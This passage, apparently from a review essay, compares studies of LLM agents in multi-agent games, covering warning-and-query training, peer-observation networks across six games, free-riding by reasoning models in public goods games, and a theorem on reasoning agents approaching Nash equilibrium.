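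CREDIT gets around this by training in stages, working on the decision to query, the wording of the warning and the use of a warning separately before combining them. The last stage rewards valid formatting, querying and correct use of warnings before counterfactual credit. All three Opus runs ended with zero credit in the situation just described, so their success must be due more to the other parts of the method than to the credit.

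With the resulting instructions, Muse and Opus each played 576 test games, split equally among the three versions of the regularity, and queried, warned and succeeded in every game. A smaller open model, OLMo-7B, reached 42.2% team success in the original version, compared with 2.9% after GEPA, but it often failed to use the warnings.

This reliability lowers the score when agents don't need to query. If the lowest option is the unsafe one, an agent can choose the highest and be right. Opus still queried every time, which never improved the score and lost each agent 0.45 per game. That loss may be acceptable if the designer can't predict which regularities will hold in use, but the agents are then following a procedure whether or not it helps.

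### The same ten agents in six games

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested one model on different games, whereas Malenfant compared models on one game. Ten copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, played for 20 rounds. By default, each agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round. An operator could add any of 90 possible links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions but not its payoffs. Some of the study's 1,080 runs tested the pattern or timing of the links instead of their number.

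The six games are:

- a discovery game, in which one agent's costly trial of an unknown option can inform everyone who sees it;
- a guessing game, in which the numbers the agents pick must add up to a hidden target;
- a stag hunt that needs all ten hunters;
- a linear public goods game with a factor of 5, so that a contributed token returns 0.5 to the giver and 5 to the group;
- a threshold game, in which contributions are useless until they total 800 tokens, after which the group shares 400 tokens in every remaining round;
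- a bar game, in which going out is worth 10 to each guest if at most six agents go and −2 if more do, while staying at home is worth 1.

Welfare here is the sum of all payoffs, with later rounds discounted by 5% per round. In the guessing game, it measures how close the group came to the target. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Game | No links | All 90 links | Trend as links increase |
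|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1,823 | 2,031 | Up |
| Guessing | −8,640 | −5,665 | Up |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | None that is significant |
| Linear public good | 9,299 | 5,514 | Down |
| Threshold public good | 3,628 | 2,793 | Down |
| Bar | 192 | 125 | Down |

More information about peers helped, or at least did no harm, in settings where copying others tends to benefit the group. It did harm in settings where agents could free-ride or crowd one another.

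In the linear game, each token contributed raises total welfare by 4, so we can calculate contributions from welfare. The agents gave an average of about 13 of their 20 tokens without links and about 6 with all links. In the bar game, the group's total with full information was slightly less than the 128 it would have had if everyone had stayed home every night. Even without links, the total was far below the best possible total of about 821.

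In the threshold game, welfare changed less regularly as links were added. It fell from 3,628 with no links to 3,057 with 40, rose to 3,572 with 70, and was lowest with all 90. Ilami and Heydari suggest that observation spreads free-riding but also helps the group coordinate on reaching the target. Both effects are plausible, but results for intermediate numbers of links varied so much between runs that the rise may be partly chance.

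In the linear game, the agents seem to have copied one another. Calculation probably doesn't explain the decline, because the others' contributions don't change which action has the higher payoff within a round. When the peers an agent could see had contributed one token more on average, it contributed about 0.4 tokens more, while peers it couldn't see had almost no effect. A model that copies less might not react to the links in this way.

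Who saw whom also affected welfare in the public goods and bar games. With 40 links, the worst arrangement split the agents into two closely linked groups joined by a bridge, and welfare was 13% to 33% lower than under the best arrangement. The arrangement made no significant difference in the two coordination games.

Ilami and Heydari present the pattern as a regularity in one population of agents, and the evidence for it is limited. They used only six games, one of them a congestion game, and their statistical test can't give a p-value below 0.05 when it compares three games with three others. They also adjusted the games in pilot runs so that information could make a difference. Some prompts also steer the agents. The linear game's prompt states that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high, and the bar game's prompt describes going out as "usually the better choice".

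### Do reasoning models free-ride?

An influential worry is that when models are trained to reason before they answer, their reasoning will lead them to act selfishly. The evidence comes from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which seven copies of a model played a linear public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without such sanctions. Each agent had 20 tokens per round. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally within the group, so a token returned 0.23 to its giver if all seven agents were in the same group.

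| Model | Type | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Traditional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69.3% |

People in the experiment this one was based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They mostly used punishment, while all the models chose rewards more often than punishment.

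The difference between o1-mini and the traditional models is large, but the table doesn't establish that reasoning caused it, because the models also differ in many other ways. With o3-mini, where only the effort setting changed, the share of low contributions was 7.2% at low effort, zero at medium and 29.5% at high. The high-effort figure and the o1-preview figure each come from a single run. These models date from early 2025 or before. Nearly all the newer models in Malenfant's scripted test understood the payoffs, and those that did ranged from never helping at a loss to always helping.

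The prompts in the public goods experiment also left out any goal, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wanted to see what models do by default. A model that isn't told whether to maximise its own tokens or the group's has to supply an objective itself, and o1-mini mostly chose its own tokens. This result reflects the objective o1-mini assumed, so the model might behave differently if the prompt named another one.

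Some researchers sort players by how many steps of strategic reasoning they take. In a level-k model, a level-0 player ignores what the others might think, a level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, and so on. In one round of a linear public goods game, every player from level 1 upwards contributes nothing, so Llama's contribution of 18.7 tokens would make it look like a level-0 player. But a sophisticated player that valued the group's total would contribute as much. Contributions alone don't show whether a player reasons shallowly or has a different objective, so Malenfant's comprehension questions are useful.

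The language of the prompt can also affect how agents play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a three-player public goods game in English and Vietnamese, in which each token contributed returned 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 to its giver. They also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. They report that cooperation depended on the incentives, the model and the language, that agents defected more towards the end, and that language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

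Multiplying the payoffs is a good test of whether models treat stated payoffs as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Multiplying such utilities by 10 only changes their unit, so an agent that maximises them should play as before. People do respond to higher stakes in money, so a model that changes its play may be reading the numbers as money. However, the payoff table in this test makes option A the cooperative one, while the text calls it defection. The text would be right if the numbers were penalties, such as years in prison.

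### Do reasoning agents approach equilibrium?

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that agents can reach stable play without special training. Kang considers an infinitely repeated game in which everyone sees all past actions. Kang calls agents "reasonably reasoning" if they update their beliefs about the others' strategies from what they observe and their choices eventually become nearly the best response to those beliefs. Kang proves that the play of such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

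Economists had proved similar results for agents who always choose an exact best response. Language models don't always do this, because their answers are partly random. Kang models them as agents who draw one guess about the others' strategies, with a probability that matches its plausibility, and then respond to it. The guesses and responses improve as evidence accumulates.

The proof has two important conditions. First, an agent's initial beliefs must give some probability to what the others actually do, which economists call a grain of truth. An agent that is certain its partner follows one of five simple strategies may never learn that it follows a sixth. Second, at least one player must be able to commit to a single action and, even when the opponent responds, do no worse than it could guarantee by randomising. Matching pennies fails this condition because either player who commits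 to heads loses every time to an opponent who responds, but could break even by randomising. The prisoner's dilemma meets it because a player who commits to defection gets the mutual-defection payoff, which the other player can't reduce.

Kang extends the theorem to agents who don't know their own payoffs in advance and only see noisy, private results after each round. These agents also draw a guess about their own payoff table, update it with each result, and plan with both guesses. Under similar conditions, they too approach an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't solve the separate problem of a researcher who doesn't know what a model is pursuing.

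To test the theory, Kang had Qwen 3.5-27B play against itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, using three ways of making decisions. In the first, the model simply answered. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and responded to it. In the third, it guessed the opponent's whole strategy and compared plans for the rest of the game. According to the theory, looking one move ahead is enough to reach an equilibrium of a single round but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed this.

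The experiment used only one model, and both players always followed the same procedure. It therefore doesn't test agents from different developers, whose results can depend heavily on their partners. A developer also has to build the third procedure around the model. This doesn't require retraining, but a model given only the rules and a history may never plan that way by itself.

Agents can also approach equilibrium without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent defection is always an equilibrium. Cooperating until the other player defects, then defecting forever, is also an equilibrium if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Agents that meet Kang's conditions could settle on either.

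### Models, prompts or payoffs

The free-riding results are therefore compatible with the theorem, and so, more surprisingly, are those of Ilami and Heydari. Contributing nothing is the equilibrium of each round of their linear game, and agents that saw more of one another moved towards it. They probably did so by copying each other, which in this game moves play in the same direction as best responding. But the formal guarantee doesn't cover any of these public goods experiments, because they all ended after a fixed number of rounds.

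Fable's behaviour is harder to predict from stated payoffs. In the scripted test, it queried in about 95% of decisions even when its share of the prize was zero, which meant giving up 0.75 at the highest cost. We can still call Fable a maximiser if its payoff function values a safe result for its partner at more than 0.75. But then it is playing a different game from the one in the prompt, with different equilibria. The same payoff function would also have to fit how rarely Fable queried in the full game, perhaps because a warning was less certain to help there.

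Some of the disagreements have a clear source. Sol and Fable chose differently with the same scripted partner, instructions and payoffs, so the difference comes from the models. Kang kept the model the same and changed the procedure, which shows that the procedure matters even when a model's training doesn't change. Ilami and Heydari also kept the model fixed, and within each game they changed only the links. But the games differed in wording as well as payoffs, so comparing them can't fully separate the effects of the two.

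The apparent conflict between o1-mini's free-riding and Fable's generosity is harder to explain, because the two experiments differ in the models, the stated goal, the number of agents and the payoffs. A contributor in the public goods game spreads a small benefit over the whole group, while an agent that queries in the scripted test saves one identifiable partner from an option labelled "unsafe". Running both models on both games would show how much of the difference comes from the models. Replacing "unsafe" with a neutral word in the scripted test, without changing the payoffs, would show how much of Fable's generosity depends on the label.
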